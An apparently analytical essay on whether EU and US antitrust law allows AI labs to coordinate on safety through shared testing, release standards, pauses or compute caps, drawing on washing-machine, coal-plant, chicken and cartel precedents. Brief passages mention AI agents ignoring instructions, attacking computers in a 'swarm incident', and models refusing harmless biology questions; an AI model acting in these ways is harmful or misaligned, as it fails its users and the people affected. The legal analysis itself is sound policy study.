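Hua and Belfield are fairly optimistic overall, concluding that competition law "should not be an insurmountable obstacle" to legitimate safety cooperation. But their optimism is based mostly on ways to stay outside Article 101(1). Where labs actually give up competing, Hua and Belfield say only that an exemption is possible and that the safety benefit may be hard to verify.

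#### What has changed since 2021

In 2023 the Commission replaced both the block exemption and the guidelines on cooperation that Hua and Belfield had applied. The new block exemption keeps the 25% threshold. Its recitals, which Felstead quotes, still describe joint research as most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities", so Hua and Belfield's advice on this point still holds. The new guidelines include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which gives labs more material on collective benefits than they had in 2021.

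Other changes make an exemption harder to obtain. Hua and Belfield mentioned the *Wouters* case law as another possible way to avoid Article 101(1), but the Court of Justice has since held in *Super League* that it does not apply to restrictions by object. The AI Act, which was only a proposal when they wrote, now requires testing and risk reduction, so labs have to show what their agreement adds to their legal duties.

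The market has also changed. Hua and Belfield could not tell whether advanced AI would be a wholly new product or an improvement on existing ones. Labs now sell each new generation of models to the customers who bought the previous one, so an authority would probably start from existing market shares, and a coalition of the leading labs would have a combined share well above 25%.

### The American comparison

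Felstead's 2025 paper examines the problem under US law. It covers some of the same forms of cooperation, as well as pooled computing power, joint development of models for safety testing, and a pause when a model breaches a safety threshold. He proposes legislation based on existing US frameworks for information sharing and joint research, together with guidance from the authorities, so that fear of antitrust law doesn't deter useful cooperation. American labs have less official guidance than European ones because in 2024 the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

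In the United States, a lab could not defend a safety agreement by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. It held that Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition leads to better goods and services, and that exceptions for potentially dangerous ones would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A lab could still argue that its agreement promotes competition, for example by giving buyers information they need to compare products.

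This refusal does not apply directly in the EU, because Article 101(3) requires courts to consider whether a restrictive agreement brings benefits that outweigh the harm. In its safer tyre example, the Commission treats safety as one of those benefits. So a European judge could not dismiss the argument about racing simply because it criticises competition, though the labs would still have to prove it.

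The Court of Justice's judgment in *API* (2014) suggests how the Court might treat a safety defence. Italian rules prevented road hauliers from charging less than minimum costs set by a body made up mostly of industry representatives. Italy defended the rules on grounds of road safety. The Court considered the defence but rejected it, because nothing linked the minimum costs to safer roads and because rules on working hours and rest would be more effective and less restrictive. The Court did not decide the case under Article 101(3), but the defence failed on the same two points that Hua and Belfield considered difficult for the Assist Clause.

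### What officials said in autumn 2026

The Commission's leaders reacted differently to the labs' proposals. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would invite AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). Two days earlier, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had defended regulation. She warned about the concentration of economic power and said European rules help to identify quickly where AI may cause problems (laSexta, *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE*, 2026). The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

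These positions are compatible if public authorities set the pace by law, because labs need no exemption to do what the law requires, but they conflict if the meetings lead to a private pact. Von der Leyen's support would not make such a pact lawful, though under the Commission's guidelines on fines, encouragement from public authorities can reduce the fine. A customer could still sue in a national court.

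Law360 reports that a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The official did not oppose them, but labs can't rely on that statement. In August, before the labs made their proposals, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he saw the biggest competitive risks in chips, power and construction. He was least worried about model development, where a joint slowdown would weaken competition.

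### Should safety agreements have a special exemption?

In the EU, the Commission could not create a special exemption by decision alone. Any block exemption must still rest on the four conditions in Article 101(3). In 2021, the EU legislature excluded certain agricultural sustainability agreements from Article 101(1) altogether, provided that their restrictions are indispensable. But the Treaty lets the legislature decide how far the competition rules apply to agriculture and contains no such clause for AI.

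Critics of an exemption distrust the companies that want one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request "a ruse". Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and others accused their US rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance.

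Mistral's complaint is stronger against a common release standard than against agreement C. The American leaders could write the standard around tests they already pass. If they paused under agreement C and Mistral did not, Mistral would have six months to catch up.

A better argument against an exemption does not depend on anyone's motives. Labs can already do much of what safety requires, such as hiring auditors, sharing test results with safeguards, adopting voluntary standards and slowing down on their own, but they cannot promise one another not to compete without legal risk. Unlike a private agreement, legislation could impose the same limit on every developer, including those that would never sign, and voters could remove the people who chose it. Private agreements also bring rivals into regular contact, which can lead to collusion. Hua and Belfield point to the detergent makers whose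 cooperation on an environmental goal turned into a cartel, for which the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever in 2011.

Even people who want more safety cooperation value competition law. In a 2022 talk, Belfield presented antitrust as an important tool for governing AI, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators in Europe and the United States are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry.

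Supporters answer that slowing down alone does not work, because a careful lab loses customers and researchers to a less careful one, and the public may end up no safer. All the labs might prefer to slow down together, but going first would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage. Legislation could solve this, but it may arrive too late, and a national law does not bind developers elsewhere.

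They also argue that uncertainty does damage even if no authority ever brings a case. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. The Commission published similar temporary guidance in April 2020, on how companies could cooperate to keep essential goods in supply during the pandemic. Hua and Belfield thought this might lead to a more flexible reading of Article 101(3), but the Commission has since withdrawn the guidance. The comparison is also limited because those companies were cooperating to increase supply, whereas labs that pause would reduce it.

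The case for official guidance is stronger than the case for an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and even Hanley and Rao propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government provides leadership. Officials could use guidance to explain how labs can share a dangerous finding without revealing a launch date. Guidance could not make agreement C or D lawful unless the labs can prove that the four conditions are met.

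## How were earlier agreements for a public benefit judged?

Competition authorities have judged several agreements in which rivals limited competition and claimed an environmental or animal-welfare benefit. Of the six most useful for comparison with AI safety, they exempted one, advised against two and fined the companies in three. The exempted agreement, on washing machines, had almost the same form as a rejected one on chicken. The difference was that only the washing-machine buyers recovered the extra money they paid.

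### Washing machines

In September 1997 Europe's makers of household appliances agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. EU energy labels rated washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. The manufacturers dropped classes E, F and G at the end of 1997 and class D two years later, apart from a few special types. They held about 90% of the European market, and 95% after others joined.

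The European Commission found in its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000; the year in the title is a misprint) that the agreement was a restriction by object. Some manufacturers already concentrated on efficient machines, and the agreement protected them from rivals with cheaper, less efficient ones. Of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, 1,718 would disappear, although the banned classes made up only 10–11% of the machines sold in 1997. Upgrading a machine would cost between €6.30 and €60, or up to 11.5% of the average price.

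The Commission did not object to how the manufacturers monitored progress. Each reported its sales by energy class to an independent consultant, who passed on only combined figures for the previous year. Labs could do the same with incident statistics under agreement A, the shared-testing agreement. Combined figures would not be enough for a warning about one dangerous model, because other labs need to know what went wrong.

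The exemption ran until the agreement expired at the end of 2001, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000). The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, while a washing machine lasted twelve years on average. It also valued the pollution avoided, with carbon dioxide at €41 to €61 per tonne. On that basis, the benefits to society were more than seven times the added purchase cost. The Commission said these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

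The Commission has since retreated from that last remark, which labs would like to rely on. Its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines count a benefit to society only to the extent that the affected buyers share in it. The guidelines include an invented case that closely follows the real one. All the producers of washing machines drop their three worst classes, which make up 35% of sales. The average buyer of such a machine pays at least €40 to €70 more, but recovers the money in one or two years. The producers had tried advertising first, but many consumers found it hard to weigh future bills against today's price. The Commission would probably exempt this agreement, counting the environmental benefits in addition to the buyers' savings.

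CECED resembles agreement B, the common release standard, because in both, companies with most of the market set a binding minimum and stop selling products that fall below it. But the washing-machine makers replaced what they withdrew with better machines that were already in the shops, while a lab whose new model fails the test may have only its previous model to sell instead. The benefit was also easy to measure by multiplying the consumption on the label by the price of electricity, but nobody can yet calculate the danger of an AI model in a similar way.

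### Five coal plants

The Dutch case is the closest to a pause, because the companies agreed to withdraw capacity without replacing it. In 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed a national Energy Agreement. As part of it, electricity producers planned to close five coal plants from the 1980s in 2016 and 2017. The plants had about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The producers' trade association asked the Dutch competition authority, the Autoriteit Consument en Markt (ACM), whether the plan was lawful.

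ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* compares the value of cleaner air from closing five coal plants with the resulting rise in electricity prices. The emission reductions are yearly averages for 2016 to 2021. ACM stopped at 2021 because it expected all five plants to have closed for commercial reasons by 2022 even without the agreement.

| Pollutant | Reduction per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
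|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.7 billion kg | Not counted | None |

National ceilings applied to the first two pollutants, so ACM valued reductions in them at the cost of other measures the Netherlands would no longer need. Fine particles had no ceiling, so ACM valued reductions in them by the health damage avoided. These benefits totalled about €30 million a year. But wholesale electricity prices would rise by about 0.9%, costing Dutch users €75 million a year and leaving them with a net loss of €45 million a year.

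ACM gave the avoided carbon dioxide no value because of the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and lets companies trade the right to emit. If the five plants emitted less, other companies could buy the unused allowances and emit more. Giving the carbon dioxide no value probably settled the case, because a value of a little under €10 a tonne would have closed the gap. At the lowest value used for the washing machines, the avoided carbon dioxide would have been worth over €190 million a year. ACM might still not have counted the full amount, since most of the people who benefit from a cooler climate don't buy Dutch electricity.

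A pause has a similar weakness. If five labs stop training, their customers can move to a lab outside the agreement, which can also rent the idle chips. The five labs would have to show that the pause reduces the overall danger rather than shifting it to a developer that may be less careful.

The producers also said they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, and their consultants added €18 million a year in saved subsidies for renewable energy. ACM found no direct causal link between these benefits and the agreement, and noted that the €18 million would not have closed the gap anyway. It accepted that such projections could be wrong in either direction, but refused to resolve the uncertainty in the companies' favour because they had to prove that the agreement met the conditions. A lab defending a pause would have much larger uncertainties to explain.

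Critics complained that ACM had judged one part of a national bargain in isolation and undervalued the environment. Don, a member of ACM's board, replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that ACM had not given an opinion on whether the closures were socially desirable. He argued that producers should not be able to choose a public interest and make their customers pay for it. If society wants some people to bear a cost for the benefit of others, he wrote, that is a political decision and the government can legislate.

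The government did so. It set minimum efficiency requirements that the old plants could not meet, and the last two closed in 2017.

ACM's analysis was not a formal ruling, and no court reviewed it. ACM never examined whether the closures were indispensable, because the agreement had already failed the test on benefits. Still, the case is discouraging for agreement C, the triggered pause, and more so for agreement D, the fixed cap. Unions, environmental groups and the government supported the electricity producers, but ACM still counted only what buyers gained and lost.

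Agreement C has some advantages, since the labs would stop only after a failed test and could start again, and the harm they hope to prevent could be far larger than the effects of dirty air. But ACM could look up the value of a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, and the labs have no comparable figure for the harm they hope to prevent. ACM's choice of 2022 as an end date also matters for a pause, because if each lab would have repaired its model on its own a few months later, only the harm avoided in those months counts.

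### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013, Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed that by 2020 they would replace all ordinary supermarket chicken with what they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would grow more slowly and have slightly more room, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The standard was a minimum, so supermarkets could still sell organic chicken and other chicken that exceeded it.

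The participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought. ACM concluded that the agreement restricted competition, and tried to measure what the improvements were worth to shoppers. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability* describes the method, an online survey in which over 1,600 consumers chose between imaginary products. For example, they might choose between a chicken that had lived 40 days at €8 a kilo and one that had lived 45 days, with more space, at €10. Anyone who picks the second is willing to pay at least €2 more a kilo for the longer life and extra space.

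On average, consumers were willing to pay 68 cents more per kilo of fillet for the animal-welfare measures. ACM added 14 cents for environmental benefits and nothing for public health, because the industry was going to meet its target for reducing antibiotics anyway. The benefits totalled 82 cents a kilo, while the added costs were €1.46. Consumers would therefore lose 64 cents a kilo, so the agreement failed the first two conditions of Article 101(3).

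ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary or would leave enough competition, the other two conditions for an exemption. Supermarkets already competed on animal welfare, so ACM saw no need for them to act together. Under the agreement, shoppers who wanted ordinary chicken could have bought it only from butchers, market stalls and small shops, which had about 5% of the market. In ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, chairman Chris Fonteijn said that better information for consumers could achieve a lot.

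The poultry economist Peter van Horne, who calculated the €1.46, objected to how ACM had used it. The figure was the extra cost to supermarkets, which they might not pass on in full, and he had assigned all of it to fillet rather than spreading it across the whole chicken. He also thought consumers did not know enough to judge the welfare measures, which experts at Wageningen University rated much more highly than consumers did, according to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*.

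Another reason to be careful with the survey is that its results did not match what people bought. Consumers said they would pay almost €12 a kilo extra for chicken with one star from the Dutch animal protection society, which was more than the full price of that chicken in the shops. Yet it had only a small share of the market. ACM put this down to poor information. People may also overstate in surveys what they would pay.

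The supermarkets argued that whichever chain moved first would lose customers to cheaper rivals. ACM's answer was weak, as Wolters Kluwer pointed out, because the welfare-friendly chicken already on sale was a niche product. A supermarket can add an expensive chicken to its shelves without much risk, but removing the cheap one is riskier.

Later events supported ACM's position, though. The parties dropped the agreement, and according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, by 2020 almost all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the Chicken of Tomorrow would have required. ACM was in effect assessing its own decision there. Independent labels helped, and chicken that carried one almost doubled its market share between 2014 and 2018.

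Agreement B has the same form as the Chicken of Tomorrow, and labs would probably make the same argument about the disadvantage of moving first. A customer survey would be a poor way to measure the agreement's benefits, because most people who pay for a chatbot know less about how a model could help someone make a pathogen than about how chickens live, and many of the possible victims are not customers. The chicken agreement was also credited with zero public health benefit, and a safety agreement may likewise get little credit for testing, given how much the AI Act already requires.

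### Agreements not to do better

In the other three cases, the companies had used technical or environmental cooperation as cover for agreeing to restrict competition more than the law allowed. In *Car Emissions*, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW in 2021 for an agreement that lasted from 2009 to 2014. It had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It saw nothing wrong with other parts of the carmakers' cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software.

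Under agreement B, the common standard could become a maximum even if no one writes that down. If engineers from several labs assure one another at a meeting that their labs won't test beyond what the standard requires, they have done much the same as the carmakers.

The case also weakens a defence of agreements C and D, because labs cannot avoid a finding of restriction by object by pointing out that they never discussed prices. They could reply that the carmakers held back something that would have protected the public, while a pause holds back something that may endanger it. The difference is real, but the labs would have to prove the danger.

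In April 2025 the Commission fined fifteen carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. The companies had agreed not to pay dismantlers for taking the cars. They had also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material it contained, so that buyers would not start choosing cars on that basis. Labs might be tempted to make a similar promise, because under agreement A a lab will report its failures more candidly if it knows that rivals won't use them in their marketing. A narrow duty to keep reports confidential is probably defensible, but a promise not to compete publicly on safety is not.

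The 2011 detergent case began with a genuine environmental project, in which makers of washing powder worked through their trade association to reduce doses and packaging. Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel then agreed to keep prices unchanged when packets got smaller, limited their promotions and eventually discussed price increases directly, none of which the project required. The Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315 million. Henkel was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

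One part of that infringement resembles agreement C. The three companies had agreed that none would use the environmental project to gain an advantage over the others, and that their market positions would stay as they were. Labs that pause together want nearly the same commitment from each other. The detergent makers could have shrunk their packets without such a promise, so to qualify for exemption, labs would have to show that a pause, unlike the packet reduction, does not work without one.

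### Does AI safety count as sustainability?

The Commission's policy on such agreements changed in 2023. Murray (2023) recalls in *Setting A Standard for Sustainability Guidance* that only a few years earlier the Commission had seemed to see competition itself as the best route to sustainable products. The new chapter on sustainability covers more kinds of benefit, but Colangelo (2024) judges that the Commission has cautiously confirmed its traditional position.

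The chapter matters to labs mainly because it contains a "soft safe harbour" for common standards. To use it, they would first have to persuade the Commission that AI safety is a sustainability objective.

The European Commission starts from the idea that society should use today's resources without preventing future generations from meeting their own needs. It extends this idea to activities that support economic, environmental and social development. Its examples, which it says are not a complete list, include climate protection, human rights, healthy food, animal welfare, and resilient infrastructure and innovation.

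AI is not on the list, but the wording is broad enough to include AI safety. A standard that keeps models from attacking power grids or hospitals fits best, because it protects infrastructure. Preventing someone from starting a pandemic with a model's help fits the concern for future generations at least as well as larger cages for hens do. But nearly all of the Commission's examples concern harm from making or consuming ordinary products, and if every serious danger to society counts, it is hard to say where the category ends. No authority has decided the point, so it would be safer for labs to ask the Commission before basing an agreement on this reading.

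The sustainability label can also help agreements outside the safe harbour. If companies show that their main aim is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether their agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects instead of treating it as a restriction by object. It won't do so if the stated aim disguises price fixing, market sharing or limits on output or innovation.

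### Could agreement B use the safe harbour?

A standard is unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions, all of them at once:

1. The procedure is transparent and every interested competitor can take part. The founding labs would have to admit Mistral and smaller developers to the drafting. They could probably still keep individual test questions secret, since publishing questions about pathogens would be dangerous and would let developers train for the test.
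2. Companies that don't want the standard come under no direct or indirect obligation to follow it. This is awkward for safety, because the most reckless developer is the least likely to join. The labs could not get cloud providers to refuse its models. If they agreed to put pressure on the developer itself, the Commission would treat that as a restriction by object.
3. The standard may bind those who join, but they must be free to apply a higher one. Agreement B satisfies this by design.
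4. The participants exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard objectively needs. As with agreement A, an independent body would have to handle results for unreleased models.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including companies that decide to adopt the standard later. A start-up would need access to the tests, and a fee that only a large lab can afford might well fail this condition.
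6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants together have at most 20% of every market affected.

The third condition removes the obstacle that agreement B meets under the rules for ordinary standards, because it lets the labs bind themselves.

The sixth condition is the hardest to meet. The five labs in the running example have 90% of EU revenue, so they would have to show that buyers hardly notice the standard. Price may not be a problem, since labs can spread the cost of testing over millions of users. Delay is more serious, because a customer who waits six months for a better model has a worse product in the meantime, and an authority could well call that a significant fall in quality. If the labs ran the tests during development and a normal release slipped by only a week or two, agreement B might meet the condition.

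An invented example in the guidelines suggests that an agreement can be lawful even if the companies involved have a large market share. In it, companies selling 85% of the clothing in the EU agree to buy and sell only clothing from producers that pay minimum wages. Textile workers' wages rise by an average of 20%, while estimates of the effect on clothing prices range from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 0.8%. The European Commission concludes that such an agreement falls outside Article 101(1).

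In another example, food manufacturers with 70% of national sales recommend limits on fat after research by a government-funded think tank. All manufacturers are likely to follow the recommendation, so the limits become maximums in practice. The Commission thinks the agreement probably doesn't restrict competition, because the companies still compete on price, taste and much else. Even if the agreement did restrict competition, the health benefits and the information would probably outweigh the loss of choice. The example is encouraging for labs that base a standard on a public institute's findings. But people who eat less fat protect their own health, whereas most of the benefit of a safe model may go to people who never use it.

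An agreement that misses one of the soft safe harbour's six conditions is not presumed to restrict competition, but it needs an individual assessment. The Commission may still examine an agreement that meets all six if prices rise or quality falls significantly, for instance because the effects of several standards add up.

The Commission has applied the sustainability chapter to at least one plan. In July 2025 it gave informal guidance to APM Terminals, a port operator that wanted to cooperate with competitors in buying electric equipment for moving containers. The Commission raised no objection, subject to safeguards. The plan was meant to bring cleaner machines into use sooner, so the guidance helps labs that want to buy or build safety tools together more than labs that want to delay a release.

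Agreements C and D do not qualify for the safe harbour, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned. Companies may agree to phase out a harmful product, and labs could compare this to withholding a model that has failed its test. But the comparison does not cover the models that the other labs stop developing under agreement C, or any model above the cap in agreement D.

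The Commission considers that Article 101 does not cover agreements between companies to obey sufficiently precise rules in a binding international treaty, even if a state that signed the treaty has not fully put those rules into effect. If governments set an exact limit on computing power in such a treaty, labs could therefore agree to respect it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI contains only general principles, which are almost certainly too vague to qualify.

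## Does a lower risk of catastrophe count as an efficiency gain?

When the Dutch competition authority assessed a plan to close five coal plants, it accepted cleaner air as a benefit but rejected the plan because the benefit was too small. Labs defending a safety agreement must first show that a lower risk of catastrophe is the kind of benefit that Article 101(3) recognises.

The first condition requires an agreement to contribute to "improving the production or distribution of goods or to promoting technical or economic ...". Technical and economic progress are alternatives, as Volkswagen argued in *Matra Hachette SA v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of First Instance, 1994), a case about the people carrier it was developing with Ford. The condition does not mention safety, though "economic progress" could be read broadly.

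The benefit must also be objective. In *Grundig v Commission EEC* (1966), usually called *Consten and Grundig*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that not every advantage the parties get from their agreement counts as an improvement. A lab therefore cannot count its own relief at no longer having to race.

### The narrow reading

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the Treaty's wording. On the narrow reading, only economic benefits count. In its 2004 Guidelines, the European Commission says that the purpose of both the competition rules and the exemption is consumer welfare and an efficient use of resources. On this view, an agreement deserves exemption if it leads companies to offer cheaper or better products and this makes up for the lost competition. Other Treaty goals, such as employment or environmental protection, count only to the extent that they fit within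 the exemption's four conditions.

This is less strict than it sounds, because the Commission counts "qualitative efficiencies" as economic benefits, as well as savings. These include new products, better ones, or the same ones sooner. The Commission says they can matter as much as lower costs or more, and admits that weighing them takes a value judgment. Besides the puncture-resistant tyre, its examples include banks that cooperated to improve cross-border payments. In general, though, it expects efficiencies to come from companies that combine their assets or hand a task to whichever company does it better.

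In *The Boundaries of EC Competition Law* (2006), Okeoghene Odudu defends a stricter version, arguing that the whole article is about economic efficiency. In his reading, the first paragraph prohibits agreements that keep buyers from getting what they would willingly pay for, and the third exempts those that make production more efficient. On that view, a pact that made the world safer without improving anyone's product or production would have no benefit that counts toward an exemption.

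The main argument for the narrow reading is that, under self-assessment, companies and national judges apply the rule. A judge in a customer's lawsuit can decide whether a product got better, but deciding how many jobs justify a higher price is closer to politics.

### The broad reading

Two works called *Article 81 EC and Public Policy* support a broader reading. In a 2002 article, Giorgio Monti described how the Commission had used exemptions to pursue other EU policies. In a 2009 book, Christopher Townley argued that the Treaty obliges authorities to consider such policies when they apply the competition rules.

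The obligation would come from clauses elsewhere in the Treaties. Article 11 TFEU requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies, and Article 7 requires those policies to be consistent with one another. Colangelo points out in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* that one could read these provisions as a duty to bring sustainability into competition policy. Articles 9 and 168 contain similar clauses on human health.

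Labs that fear a model will help someone release a pathogen can point to the health clauses, but no clause fits as well if they fear losing control of a model. Article 196 requires the EU to encourage cooperation between member states against natural and man-made disasters, but not to build that aim into its other policies. Even when a clause applies, it doesn't specify how the Commission must take its aim into account, so the Commission could answer that it already considers health whenever a safer product reaches buyers.

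#### Metro, Remia and Ford/Volkswagen

The broad reading also rests on older cases, beginning with the CJEU's *Metro v Commission* (1977). SABA, a German maker of televisions and radios, sold only through approved dealers, and its wholesalers had to agree supply estimates six months ahead. The Commission exempted the arrangement. Metro, a self-service wholesaler, argued that the conditions shut it out, but the Court rejected its challenge. The Court said that workable competition could be reconciled with "objectives of a different nature", provided that the restrictions were essential and did not eliminate competition. It also counted steadier employment under the first condition, because this "improves the general conditions of production, especially when market conditions are unfavourable".

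The phrase about other objectives is probably the most useful one in the case law for a lab, though it is more modest in context. The objective the Court then discussed was the survival of specialist dealers alongside cheaper ways of selling. The Court listed employment last among the benefits, after steadier supplies, a wider range of products and spare parts for repairs.

The CJEU repeated the sentence about employment in *Remia v Commission* (1985). Nutricia, a Dutch food company, had sold a sauce business and a pickle business and had promised not to compete with the buyers. The promise for sauces ran for ten years, and the Commission thought four were enough. *Remia BV v. Commission of the European Communities*, an entry in the trade-union case-law database ETUCLEX, cites the judgment as one in which the Court took social aspects into account. The Court did so, but it still upheld the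 Commission's refusal to exempt the longer period.

In its 1992 Ford/Volkswagen decision, the Commission noted that the factory was the largest foreign investment ever made in Portugal and would help reduce regional disparities. It added that this would not be enough if the agreement failed the four conditions, "but it is an element which the Commission has taken into account". Matra complained that the Commission had invented a ground of "exceptional circumstances" to rescue the project. The Court of First Instance answered that the Commission had considered these circumstances "only supererogatorily", meaning that it would have granted the exemption without them.

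In a merger case about the mineral-water company Vittel, quoted in ETUCLEX's *Comité Central d'Entreprise de la Société Anonyme Vittel v. Fédération Générale Agroalimentaire*, the same court went a little further and accepted that the Commission may have to examine how a merger affects employees. But mergers have their own regulation, so labs could use that case only by analogy.

No public goal justified an exemption by itself in these cases. *Metro* and Ford/Volkswagen also involved ordinary commercial benefits, and in *Remia* the exemption failed. The Commission cites *Metro* and *Matra Hachette* in its 2004 Guidelines as support for the narrow reading. This has some basis, since the CJEU took employment into account by tying it to the conditions of production, which are the Treaty's own terms. The recent *Super League* judgment also supports the narrow reading, because the Court required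 FIFA and UEFA to show real efficiency gains, however laudable their aims.

But nobody has overruled *Metro* either. A public goal can apparently count if the parties can describe it as an improvement in how companies make or sell something. It is unclear from the cases how loose that connection can be, but the one in *Metro*, steadier employment from six-month supply forecasts, is already fairly loose.

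### What the Commission added in 2023

The Commission's 2001 guidelines on cooperation between competitors had a chapter on environmental agreements, which the 2011 version dropped. Colangelo links the omission to the Commission's stricter view of non-economic factors after 2004. The sustainability chapter of 2023 partly reverses this but still uses the word "efficiency".

In that chapter, the European Commission says the first condition covers efficiencies "in broad terms". Its examples include less polluting ways of making or distributing goods, better production conditions, more resilient infrastructure and fewer supply chain disruptions. It also counts agreements that bring sustainable products to market sooner or make products easier to compare.

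Some of these would have qualified under the 2004 Guidelines anyway. Cleaner production is the important addition for labs, because a factory that pollutes less can benefit other people even if its product and costs stay the same. The Commission had already counted such a benefit in its decision on washing machines, but it has now included the principle in general guidance.

Resilience helps labs in another way, because its value lies in breakdowns that never happen. This suggests that a lower risk can be a benefit even if the harm would probably not have occurred. The tyre example already implied as much. Most drivers never have a tyre collapse at speed, yet the Commission counts the removal of that danger as an objective benefit for all of them. If it accepts a smaller chance of a crash, it has no obvious reason to refuse a smaller chance of a catastrophe merely because it is a chance.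 (How labs could show the size of that chance is another matter.)

A lab could rely on these examples even if AI safety turned out not to be a sustainability objective. The Commission says that sustainability agreements are not a separate category under Article 101, and it is interpreting the wording of the first condition, which applies to every agreement. However, the Commission refers to benefits that come from "the use of particular ingredients, technologies and production processes", which are benefits of making things differently. The analogy is therefore weaker for safety agreements in which labs agree not to make something.

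The labs should also be careful about arguing that the agreement would stop careless labs from undercutting careful ones in a race. In its 2004 Guidelines, the Commission rejects any claim that companies may restrict competition to ensure fair conditions of competition, since that is the legislator's job. In 2023 it was slightly more receptive, saying that sustainability standards can level the playing field between producers under different regulatory requirements. Even so, safer models are a much better candidate for an efficiency gain than fairer competition between labs.

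### Three ways to describe the benefit

#### Better products for users

The easiest argument is that safety improves a model's quality. A bank that uses an AI agent wants it to follow its instructions, keep customers' data private and not attack other people's computers. The swarm incident that Amodei cited is the kind of failure a customer would pay to avoid. Preventing such failures is an ordinary qualitative efficiency, and Hua and Belfield also accepted that safer AI could count as an efficiency.

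Agreement A, on shared testing, fits this description well, since a lab that learns of a fault in a rival's model can check its own for the same fault. Agreement B, the common release standard, also fits well, because buyers would get models that have passed a test. Under agreement C, the triggered pause, buyers would also get a better-tested model, but only when the pause ends. Agreement D, the fixed cap, hardly fits. It limits the capability of the models the labs sell or the computing power used to make them, and does not by itself make any model more reliable.

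Treating safety as product quality leaves out much of the catastrophe. Product quality covers accidents that would hurt the customer, and it covers loss of control fairly well, since customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. It covers deliberate misuse badly, because the customer misusing the model wants the harmful output. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen is no better for most of its users, who never ask for such help, and some users will find it worse because it also refuses harmless questions about biology.

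#### Less harm to other people

Labs could instead compare a dangerous model to a polluting factory, since both can harm people other than the buyer, even if the product suits the buyer perfectly. This comparison describes catastrophic risk most accurately, and in principle all four agreements reduce that harm. Shared testing finds faults, a standard keeps faulty models off the market, and a pause or a cap keeps models from being built.

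Apart from the 2023 examples, the labs could cite *Compagnie Générale Maritime* (2002), a case about shipping lines that had agreed on inland transport charges. The Court of First Instance held that benefits need not arise in the market where companies restrict competition. They could extend to "any service the quality or efficiency of which might be improved". Read literally, that would include a hospital that runs better because no AI agent has attacked it. The European Commission quotes the judgment in its 2004 Guidelines but stresses that the same customers used both the shipping and inland transport services. The labs would therefore still have to address who receives the benefit under the second condition.

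The Commission says that a supplier may be able to forbid all its distributors to sell to certain users, without this counting as a restriction of competition, if the product's dangerous nature makes the ban objectively necessary for safety or health. Labs could cite this passage on Hua and Belfield's open question about keeping AI away from criminals. However, it concerns a supplier and its distributors, and the Commission would be much less receptive to competitors who agree among themselves whom to refuse.

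An authority might also care about a difference between pollution and misuse. A factory pollutes every day as part of production, while a model harms outsiders only if it malfunctions or someone misuses it, so the damage may depend on another person's crime. I would not expect this to change the kind of benefit, since a product can be better because it prevents other people's crimes, as a lock does. But it makes the comparison with cleaner production less exact.

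#### Progress in safety methods

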